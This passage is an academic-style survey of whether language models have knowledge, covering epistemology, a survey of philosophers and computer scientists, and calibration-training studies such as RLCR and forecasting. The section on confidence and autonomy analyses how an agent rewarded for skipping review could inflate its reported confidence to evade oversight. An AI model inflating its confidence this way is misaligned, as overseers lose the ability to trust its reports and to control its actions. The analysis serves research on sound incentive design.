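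A better reply is that knowers can use the same information in many ways. A thermostat responds to one quantity in one way, whereas a model that has the location of the Koraku-en garden can use it to plan a journey, correct a guidebook or answer a question in Portuguese, and can combine these uses in ways nobody prepared it for. This flexibility comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between thermostats and knowers. But reliabilists already accept a vague threshold for how reliable a process must be, and a second vague threshold doesn't seem much worse.

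Piccinini and Hetherington defend a stricter account along similar lines. On their view, knowing that P is a kind of know-how: knowing how to represent the fact that P, ground the representation in that fact, use it to guide action when needed, and store traces of it. An ordinary thermostat fails the last condition because it stores no traces of past temperatures. Grounding is the hardest condition for language models to meet. A text-only model's information about the garden comes from what people wrote about it, perhaps copied many times over. People learn much of what they know about distant places in the same way, but they have at least seen other gardens. The account is also about nervous systems that control organisms, so extending it to a computer program would take a further argument.

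### Whose knowledge is it?

Another objection accepts that the information is useful but denies that the system knows it. Goddu, Noë and Thompson make this objection in *LLMs don’t know anything*, a reply to Yildirim and Paul. They argue that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. Both are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. In their view, language models are also tools that perform our tasks and have none of their own.

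The comparison fits some cases better than others. A mapmaker knows where each town is and puts it there on purpose. But when a traveller asks a model where the Koraku-en garden is, the engineers who built the model may never have heard of it. Guidebook writers know where it is, but they neither built the model nor are using it. So there may be no maker or user of the model who knows the answer when the model gives it.

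A library can hold a fact that every living person has forgotten, but the library doesn't know that fact, so storing a fact doesn't show that a language model knows it. However, a library's readers have to find the right book, understand the question and put two passages together, and a language model does some of this work itself. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough for knowledge.

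Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction cannot provide an understanding of causes. Someone who sees lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing the sequence, or what would change it. They think people learn about causes by acting and seeing what difference it makes, and that no amount of observation can replace this. If they are right, language models will lack much of what people know about the world. But knowing which city a garden is in doesn't require understanding causes, so the argument leaves much of Paul's modest claim intact.

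Their point about agency is more fundamental, because Stalnaker's idea is about action. The ant is trying to get back to its nest, but a model answering a question has no purpose of its own, and Goddu and colleagues conclude that it does not really *do* anything. A clerk who spends all day on other people's tasks still knows what is in the files, but the clerk also has purposes outside work, so this example doesn't settle whether something with no purposes of its own could know anything.

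This objection is at least specific about what is missing. Many critics say only that a language model is "just" a next-word predictor, so that a question about the Moon landing is really a question about which words usually follow it in English text. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, complain that such critics do not specify or substantiate the capacities models supposedly lack. A description of what a network computes does not by itself rule out knowledge, any more than a description of neurons does. The wider dispute is between those who credit models with human-like capacities and those who see shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace it to old disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. More test results alone are therefore unlikely to end it.

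Some researchers now describe AI systems as agents while leaving aside whether they know things. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, defines an epistemic AI agent as one that can pursue epistemic goals, such as gaining information or avoiding error, without sustained human input, and can actively shape the information environment around it. They have in mind systems that might run experiments, report news, teach, or decide what an archive keeps.

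They distinguish a narrow sense of epistemic agency from a broad one. In the narrow sense, an agent works on its own beliefs, for example by questioning them to justify them better. In the broad sense, which their definition uses, an agent changes things outside itself, such as a shared body of knowledge. They leave open whether AI systems can form justified beliefs, because they think the systems' effects on people and on other systems are what matter for ethics and safety.

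A system could therefore be an epistemic agent without knowing anything, for example if it searched for the truth but always got it wrong. In a footnote, however, Marchal and colleagues align their approach with reliabilism and say that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as it reliably tracks it. Their definition only partly answers Goddu and colleagues, because it describes systems that pursue goals over many steps, but people may still have set all of those goals.

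### Animal knowledge and reflective knowledge

The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagines a surgeon secretly implanting a device in the head of a man called Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and makes him believe the correct figure. Truetemp has no idea why these beliefs occur to him, and he never checks them. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp does not know the temperature, although his beliefs about it are true and come from a reliable process.

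Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge can help make sense of this case. According to *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024), animal knowledge requires only that a reliable process produce the belief. Reflective knowledge also requires awareness that the process is reliable, so that the knower can recognise that they know. Truetemp would then have only animal knowledge of the temperature, and people who deny that he knows it may have reflective knowledge in mind.

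Hila grants that neural networks have something like animal knowledge, since they learn from data and generalise, but argues that language models lack reflective knowledge because they have no access to the reasons their claims are well founded. They also lack access to what Hila calls ground truth, because people control the samples they learn from and because they cannot evaluate evidence. Hila illustrates reflective knowledge with transfinite numbers, which are larger than every finite number. Someone can accept that they exist because mathematicians say so, but only a person who understands the proof can justify the claim. On this view, a language model reliably transmits what other people have already justified, but it transmits their errors just as reliably.

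If learning a fact from someone else ruled out knowing it, people would know very little. Most people who know that the Koraku-en garden is in Okayama have read it somewhere. Hila accepts this, and argues that people with limited time can justify only a fraction of their beliefs for themselves and must trust others for the rest, but expects them to evaluate how reliable their sources are. A student with a textbook and a language model both get the fact second-hand, so the difference between them has to be that the student can ask whether the textbook is reliable.

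Models also do more than transmit existing knowledge. If a model correctly multiplies two eight-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, there was no justified answer for it to pass on. It may be transmitting the method, but so is a schoolchild who learned long multiplication from a teacher. Hila holds that a new result from a model counts as knowledge only if people can explain it. That is a sensible rule for a scientific community deciding what to accept, but using it to decide whether the model itself knows the product assumes the reflective standard that is in dispute.

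Hila concedes, and Paul claims, that present systems have a low grade of knowledge that depends on reliability. They disagree mainly about how much it is worth. Hila worries that people who rely on it will stop understanding things for themselves, and holds that only justification by reasons produces knowledge in the full sense.

Calibration matters more for reflective knowledge than for animal knowledge. The ant doesn't need to know how often it gets home. But anyone who is aware of their own reliability should be more confident about what they are good at than about what they are bad at. A system behaves as if it had that awareness if its confidence is calibrated and tends to be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. It might, however, have learned only to match certain kinds of question with certain levels of confidence, without any access to why they match. Similarly, Truetemp,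 whose implant gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, could have a second implant that made him feel 95% sure whenever the first was 95% reliable, and he would still know nothing about either implant.

### Five definitions and a survey

Much of this disagreement depends on what "know" means. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, set out five definitions from philosophy, adapt them to language models, and suggest how to test for most of them. They were dissatisfied with the common practice in computer science of crediting a model with a fact if it fills in the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". A model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and then put "Hamburg" when the wording changes.

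They count a model as believing a statement if the model gives it high confidence compared with the alternatives. Their true-belief definition of knowledge, taken from Crispin Sartwell, also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that implies it is false. This rules out a lucky guess, because the model would lack those related beliefs.

The table lists each definition and how the surveyed philosophers and computer scientists rated it on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings of 1–2 count as disagreement and 4–5 as agreement.

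| Definition | A model knows a statement if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | it is true and the model believes it in the stronger sense | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | it is true, the model believes it, and the model or its inference is at least partly interpretable | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | it is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
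| Intellectual virtue | it is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | the model probably believes it and its relevant consequences, and these are true | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Some of these definitions are loose versions of the originals. Fierro and colleagues credit justified true belief to Robert Nozick, who is better known for replacing justification with a condition much like sensitivity. They base the "knowledge bank" on Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge cannot be analysed into simpler parts. But Williamson holds that only truths can be known, and a bank could contain falsehoods, so the heavy vote against this definition is little evidence against his theory. The virtue definition comes from Linda Zagzebski and the prediction definition from J. L. Austin.

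The prediction definition is the closest of the five to Paul's instrumental knowledge, and most of the philosophers rejected it. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their question put some people off because it suggested that knowledge must serve a practical goal.

Fierro and colleagues list several things that might justify a model's belief under the justified-true-belief account of knowledge, including a chain of reasoning, a citation, the training text behind the answer and, following an earlier proposal, the probability given by a calibrated model. The last would make knowledge very easy to attain, because high confidence already counts as belief on their definitions. If the same probability also counted as justification, a calibrated model would know every true statement to which it gave high confidence. This is the shortest form of the argument from calibration,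 and the lottery is a counterexample to it.

The survey also asked directly whether language models know things now. Of the philosophers, 11% said that they do and 54% that they don't, while 34% of the computer scientists said that they do and 31% that they don't. Asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers said yes and 33% no, compared with 55% and 21% of the computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. A separate definition of knowledge for non-humans had the support of 33% of the philosophers and 44% of the computer scientists, while 30% and 34% wanted the same definition for humans and non-humans.

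These figures come from 105 volunteers, whom Fierro and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. About 53 were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists, so the 11% is roughly six philosophers. They answered in 2024, about the models of that time. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about language models because they prefer slightly different definitions of knowledge. That may be part of the reason, but the groups probably also disagree about whether models meet the definitions. They gave fairly similar support to justified true belief and to intellectual virtue, yet the share who said that models know things now was three times as high among computer scientists as among philosophers.

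### Testing what a model knows

To show how much the choice of definition of knowledge matters, Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur, and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief test for "platypuses are mammals".

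Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model passes the test for justified true belief. When they asked it for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals and added that platypuses belong to an unusual group of mammals, the monotremes, which lay eggs. They also conclude that it passes the prediction test, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly every mammal and the test only requires the consequences to hold for the most part.

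The failure is less serious than it sounds. Many zoologists would say in conversation that mammals don't lay eggs, just as people say that birds fly, without meaning that there are no exceptions. No person could meet the full true-belief condition, because someone who believes the axioms of arithmetic does not believe every theorem that follows from them. In practice, researchers can only check a sample of consequences. A test that allows a few failures among the relevant consequences looks more reasonable for both people and machines.

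The success is also open to doubt, because an explanation that a model writes on request may not have influenced its earlier answer. The correct steps show that the model can produce a justification, but not that its belief is based on one. Fierro and colleagues note that someone has to verify the reasoning. They propose that researchers could instead trace the belief to training text that states the fact clearly.

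They describe a test for intellectual virtue, the definition that philosophers liked best, but do not apply it to the platypus example. A researcher would trace the answer to its source in the training text and then check whether the model distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones. That check could use a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests for the distinction in the network's internal activity. If the fact is in the prompt instead, the researcher would have to show that the model used it. A positive result would bear on Hila's objection as well as Zagzebski's definition, because a model that could tell good sources from bad and relied on the good ones would be doing some of what Hila asks of a student with a textbook.

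## The view that scale and better training will close the gap

A language model can name the right city for a famous garden and then, just as confidently, give the wrong opening hours for a small one. Some optimists attribute such errors to how developers train models rather than to the type of network. Current training rewards guessing, they argue, so a better objective would get models to express uncertainty, and larger models trained on more data would be uncertain less often. Models would gradually come closer to knowing things without a new architecture.

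The complaint about guessing concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers who train models to reason usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.1, so guessing beats abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Many public tests of language models score answers the same way, and some researchers want to change that too.

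A better training objective can make a model's stated confidence match the information in the network, but it can't supply facts the network never learned. Proponents of this view rely on scale to add the missing facts.

### Calibration in larger models

Some of the early evidence for this view came from Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compared four base models, which have learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, larger models assigned better-calibrated probabilities to the letters. Calibration also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples.

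This is roughly what one would expect, since next-token training uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. But the good results depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got significantly worse. Larger models were better calibrated overall, but across BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

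For open-ended questions, each model estimated P(True), the probability that an answer it had produced was correct. This is harder than choosing between given options, because models tend to find their own answers plausible. The estimates were still well calibrated when the prompt contained solved examples, and answers with a P(True) above one half were right more often than answers in general. The solved examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model several of its attempts at a question before asking it to judge one of them also helped.

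The other measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, and it needs no proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a small classifier to the network and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would answer correctly. If a model gets a question right in 12 of 30 attempts, the correct P(IK) is 0.4. After training on trivia questions, the classifier could predict to a fair extent which questions about arithmetic, programming and story endings the model would get right, but it was poorly calibrated on these tasks. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document that answered the question, although the classifier was trained only on questions without documents.

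Kadavath and colleagues argue that a model needs some self-knowledge to give calibrated estimates of whether it can answer a question. Such self-knowledge would be a step towards Sosa's reflective knowledge, but calibration alone can't establish it, since even System A is calibrated. Discrimination is better evidence, but a classifier could achieve it by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability that had trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so P(IK) seems to reflect something about the particular model as well as general difficulty.

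### What later training did to confidence

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model trains on those predictions. Kadavath and colleagues found that the option probabilities of RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but that adjusting the temperature mostly fixed this on several tests. The adjustment divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. For example, if a model gives two options probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, setting T = 2 reduces the odds from 49 to 1 to their square root, 7 to 1, and the first probability falls to 0.875. Since a single constant mostly fixed the calibration, RLHF seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying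 the information behind it, which is consistent with the optimistic view.

Right-or-wrong rewards had a more mixed effect in the experiments of Damani and colleagues. Before this training, their base model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 39.7% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, their multi-paragraph test, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 63.0% and lowered ECE to 0.37, the figures given earlier. ECE fell only because the model, still almost always certain, was right more often. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In these experiments, then, ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration only outside the training domain.

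The reward did not score the model's confidence, because the researchers asked for a confidence figure only during testing. Damani and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test on which training for reasoning often made models worse at declining questions they shouldn't answer. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article about the same research, describes today's most capable reasoning models as giving every answer with the same certainty, but the experiments used a model with only 7 billion parameters.

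### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, writes an answer, discusses how uncertain the answer is, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer, and the reward is

R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score.

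| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

It isn't obvious that the two terms work well together, because a model might do best by choosing an answer it could be very sure was wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that it would not. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected value of the first term is p, and the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as before. The expected reward is therefore

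p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09.

A guess with a 10% chance of being right now earns 0.01 on average if the model reports 10% confidence, and −0.80 if it reports 100%. A calibrated guess still scores slightly better than abstaining. RLCR therefore trains a model to state its confidence in a guess rather than withhold it, and users can decide which answers to ignore.

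Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores at best −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero scores 0. Damani and colleagues raise this objection to two earlier methods that trained only for calibration.

The logarithmic score fails in place of the Brier score for a similar reason. The reward would be 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With q = p, its expected value is

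p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is about −0.19 when p is 0.5, and it stays below zero until p reaches about 0.65. A model whose best answer had a 50% chance of being right would therefore score higher by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. A bigger bonus for correctness would lower the 65% threshold but never remove it, because near p = 0 the logarithmic penalty grows faster than any fixed multiple of p. Damani and colleagues show that a proper rule with bounded scores avoids the problem if the bonus is large enough.

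The proof takes p as given. But any particular answer is either right or wrong, as the paper notes in a footnote, so p must describe the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computing power. A network that could not tell questions apart would maximize its reward by giving every answer the same confidence figure, as System A does, so the reward favours calibration at whatever level of detail the network can manage.

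### How much better is the confidence?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from about two-thirds of the questions so that some would be hard or impossible to answer. The table compares the resulting model with the base model and with three ways of getting a confidence estimate from the ordinarily trained model. The separate classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right.

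| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary training, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary training, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
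| **Average of six other datasets** | | | | |
| Base model, stated | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary training, stated | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, token probability | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RLCR, stated | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 came with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. It looks less impressive when compared with a model that gets the same answers right but assigns 62.1% confidence to every answer. That model would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235, which is only about 0.025 worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 means that, ignoring ties, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in nearly a third of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

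The ordinarily trained model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. They were far too high, but Platt scaling could probably have corrected much of that without changing their order. So on HotpotQA, RLCR seems mainly to have made the model's stated confidence reflect information that was already in the token probabilities after ordinary training. That is valuable because users see the stated figure, but it doesn't show that the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

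The results on the other datasets are better evidence that RLCR taught the model something general. These datasets include obscure trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science, none of which were part of this training. A model with RLCR's average accuracy on the six datasets that always gave 62.1% as its confidence would have had an average Brier score of about 0.25. RLCR scored 0.21, and its AUROC of 0.68 was well above the 0.60 for token probabilities. However, its ECE of 0.21 is still large. A model with a gap of that size might assign 80% confidence to answers that were right 59% of the time.

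Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence in competing answers was consistent. They asked the model each question several times, averaged its confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on less familiar datasets, though not as high as with ordinary training. Being 70% confident in each of two rival answers is incoherent in van Fraassen's sense, because no course of events could vindicate both figures.

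The reward seems to matter more than the written discussion of uncertainty. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained model to discuss its uncertainty before giving a figure, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the ordinarily trained model's.

In mathematics, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. A variant first trained on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis reached an ECE of 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The researchers suspect that the extra training caused it to lose some of what it had learned earlier.

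Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) also train with a proper scoring rule in *ConfTuner*, but without reinforcement learning. Their method takes the probability that a model gives to each confidence score from 0 to 100 and trains the model to lower the average squared error of the scores, weighted by those probabilities. This average is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the score nearest the true chance of being right. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on five datasets. Average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model. The scoring rule and training questions were the same for all three, so the starting model matters too.

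Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) deal more directly with rival answers in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They train a model to list several answers, each with its own confidence. When only one answer can be right, they penalize lists whose confidences add up to more than 1. On a medical dataset, this model found more of the plausible diagnoses in a list of three than a model trained with single-answer RLCR found in three attempts. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

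### Training on forecasts

RLCR needs questions whose answers someone has already checked. Forecasting readily supplies them, because anyone can wait to see what happens. Forecasting also fits the idea of probabilistic knowledge, since a forecaster may have the best possible credence about an election without being in a position to know who will win.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. The model read summaries of news articles from before a cutoff date and gave a probability that the event would happen within the next 7 to 90 days. One question was whether US inflation would be at least 4% in an official report for March 2026. The researchers trained the model five times with different proper scoring rules as the reward, and tested each version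 on 965 further questions.

| Scoring rule used as reward | Brier | ECE | AUROC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

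About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have a Brier score of about 0.204. The original model beat that by 0.018, and the version trained on the Brier score beat it by 0.039, more than twice as much. Much of the improvement probably came from better calibration, since the original model's ECE of 0.110 accounts for at least about 0.012 of its Brier score, and AUROC rose only from 0.725 to 0.751.

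The logarithmic score works here because the model has to give a probability for the event in the question and can't choose what it is scored on. The score fails in RLCR, where a model could answer a trivia question with something sure to be wrong. Turtel and colleagues also limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which kept the penalty for a confident mistake finite.

All five scoring rules have the same ideal forecast, yet the trained models differed. Beta(8,8) gave the weakest results, probably because it gives most weight to errors around 50%, whereas most of these events were unlikely. The model trained with the Brier rule seemed to extract the most information from the news, and the one trained with the logarithmic rule had the least random variation in its forecasts. A proof that a rule is proper establishes which forecast would score best, but not how close limited training will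 bring a model to it. The comparison used one base model and, for most of the rules, one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Where nobody can check the answers, a model might learn from another model's judgement. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this on mathematics, where an answer key was available for comparison. Their calibrated judge scored the answers of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, without seeing the key. The small model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when it trained on the key. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, so the judge's scores account for most of the gain. But the judge had about fifteen times as many parameters as the small model, and Agnihotri and Kapoor were testing their own company's product. The experiment did not test whether a model could learn as much from a judge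 no better than itself, which is what the largest models would have to do.

### Overconfidence before training begins

Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, trace overconfidence to an earlier stage than the reward. They observed that a neural network with random starting parameters can be very confident about its classifications before it has learned anything, and they suggest that this early bias persists through training.

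Their remedy is a warm-up in which the network first trains on images of random noise with randomly chosen labels. Because the labels have nothing to do with the images, the network does best by spreading its confidence evenly, at about 10% each for ten classes. It then trains on real images. In a six-layer network trained on 4,000 photographs, the warm-up reduced ECE and raised accuracy, and the remaining difference between average confidence and accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The networks were also less confident on unfamiliar kinds of input. The effect was greatest in deep networks with little training data.

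The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. In its announcement, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, KAIST links random starting parameters to fabrication in generative AI and expects the method to help there. However, the main experiments used small image classifiers, and the same cause may not explain overconfident chatbots. Language models normally start with random parameters too, yet Kadavath and colleagues' base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while their RLHF models looked miscalibrated. For language models, at least on that kind of question, later training is a more likely cause than random starting parameters.

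The two studies also seem to conflict on scale, because Cheon and Paik found that calibration got worse as networks became more complex. The amount of training data may explain the conflict. Cheon and Paik saw the worst calibration when a network was large for its training set, which could be as small as a few thousand images, whereas all the models in the Anthropic study had trained on 850 billion tokens. If so, the optimistic view depends on data growing along with the models, and there may not be much more text to find about obscure facts.

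### When confidence earns autonomy

Training with a proper scoring rule assumes that the score is the only reward that depends on the model's reported confidence. But a company might let a coding agent change its software without review whenever the agent reports at least 90% confidence. If training also rewards the agent for getting work done without review, it has an incentive to report 90% even when its accuracy is lower. Lovén, Do and colleagues argue in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (May 2026) that combining these rewards makes inflated confidence the best policy.

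Suppose the agent loses the squared difference between its reported confidence and its true chance of success, and gains 0.05 whenever the company approves its work. If its true chance is 80%, it loses 0.01 by reporting 90% but gains 0.05 from the approval. It comes out ahead by inflating its confidence whenever the squared difference is below 0.05, which is the case for true chances from about 68% up to the 90% threshold. The company would see 90% confidence on all of these tasks, but if their true chances were spread evenly over that range, only about 79% would succeed.

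A smoother rule doesn't restore accuracy. If the chance of approval equals the reported confidence, the best report exceeds the true probability by half the ratio of the autonomy reward to the weight on calibration, which is 2.5 percentage points in this example. Lovén and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule stops being proper once any part of the reward for acting depends on the reported confidence. Small amounts of inflation are also hard to detect, because the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation. Detecting five percentage points takes on the order of 400 scored reports.

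They conclude that an agent can't be fully helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once when there are tasks it can't do reliably. It can choose the best action and ask permission when unsure, choose the best action and overstate its confidence, or keep to safe actions that it can honestly be confident about. They tested the theory's predictions by generating several responses and selecting the ones with the highest combined reward. The predictions held, including with two other families of models.

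The objection does not apply to RLCR as Damani and colleagues ran it, because the reward for a correct answer was the same whatever confidence the model gave. It may apply to RLHF if people who compare responses prefer more confident ones. The objection will matter more as companies use confidence to decide what agents may do unsupervised.

Developers can reduce the inflation by giving calibration much more weight than autonomy, and Lovén and colleagues themselves describe the conflict as a trade-off rather than a catastrophe. An overseer could also correct for inflation of a known size. That would work for the smooth rule, where every report is too high by the same amount. It would not work for the threshold, where true chances of 70% and 88% both become reports of 90% and no later adjustment can separate them.

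Lovén and colleagues propose two ways out, commitment and role separation. Both preserve helpfulness and calibration but give up full autonomy. Commitment has a precedent in a 2014 result by Chen and colleagues, who showed that accurate reports become optimal again if the decision maker commits to choosing at random, gives every option some chance, and corrects the scores accordingly. Lovén and colleagues argue that this repair isn't available when the agent's gain comes from the task itself rather than from a payment the overseer controls.

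One way to separate the roles would be to take the confidence from a different model that isn't rewarded for approval. In the RLCR experiments, a separate classifier did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, but on the six other datasets its AUROC was 0.58, against 0.68 for the model that judged its own answers. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model which produces both the answer and the confidence can use the same internal information for both. Using a separate model would remove the reward for exaggerating, but that model may also lack some of this information.

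## The view that knowledge requires a different architecture

A better reward can change how confident a language model sounds, but the model still produces its answers one token at a time. Some critics think this way of producing answers is the main obstacle to knowledge, and that no reward or amount of data can remove it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give one of the most detailed recent defences of this view in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They hold that a language model automates language rather than thought, so its answers can be accurate and even calibrated without the model having judged anything.

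Their argument combines claims about how models work with claims about what knowledge takes:

1. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token from a learned probability distribution.
2. Nothing in this process treats a true continuation differently from an equally likely false one.
3. Larger models estimate the probabilities better but write in the same way.
4. To know something, a system must form a belief, check it against evidence and be able to revise it.
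5. All of this has to happen inside the system itself.

If all five claims are true, a language model knows nothing, however large it is. Experiments can test the argument's claims about the process of writing, but they can't show that knowledge requires checking and revision. A reliabilist who thinks that ants know their way home will deny that it does.

### Text generation as a walk on a graph

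Quattrociocchi and colleagues picture a language model as a graph in which points represent tokens and arrows carry the probability of moving from one token to another. After "The Koraku-en garden is in", a model might give "Okayama" a probability of 0.90 and "Kyoto" 0.06. The model draws one token, adds it to the text, works out new probabilities and draws again, so an answer is a path through the graph. Developers can adjust how often the model picks unlikely tokens, but this doesn't add a test of truth. Nor does scale, which the paper says "sharpens likelihood, not validity". The same process can produce either "Kyoto" or "Okayama", so on this view fabrication is part of normal operation. Some theorists have tried to prove that it is unavoidable.

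Suppose ten web pages give the same date for a minor battle, but nine were copied from the tenth, which had an 80% chance of being right. A model that predicts these pages well will assign the date a probability close to 1, because all ten pages contain it. More training on them will push that probability even closer to 1, though the date still has a 20% chance of being wrong.

The graph picture proves less than it seems to, however. In a simple walk on a graph, the next step depends only on the current point. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) points out that a language model's next token depends on the whole text so far and on how the network's many layers process it. Giving every possible text its own point would repair the picture, but a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁴⁷ texts of 100 tokens, far too many for any network to store the arrows between them. The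 network has to calculate the arrows, and the picture leaves out how it does so. A program that worked out 7 × 8 and then put all its probability on "56" would also be walking on the graph. Whether a model treats truth and falsehood differently depends on the calculation, and researchers have found signals inside networks that partly separate true statements from false ones.

The slogan also fits some kinds of training better than others. A base model learns only to predict text, but reinforcement learning with checked answers rewards correctness directly. In the experiments of Damani and colleagues, this training greatly raised a small model's accuracy on the kind of question it was trained on. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could say of this training, as they do of RLHF, that it merely adjusts statistical tendencies. But a tendency to give right answers is close to what reliabilists mean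 by reliability.

### Seven differences from human judgment

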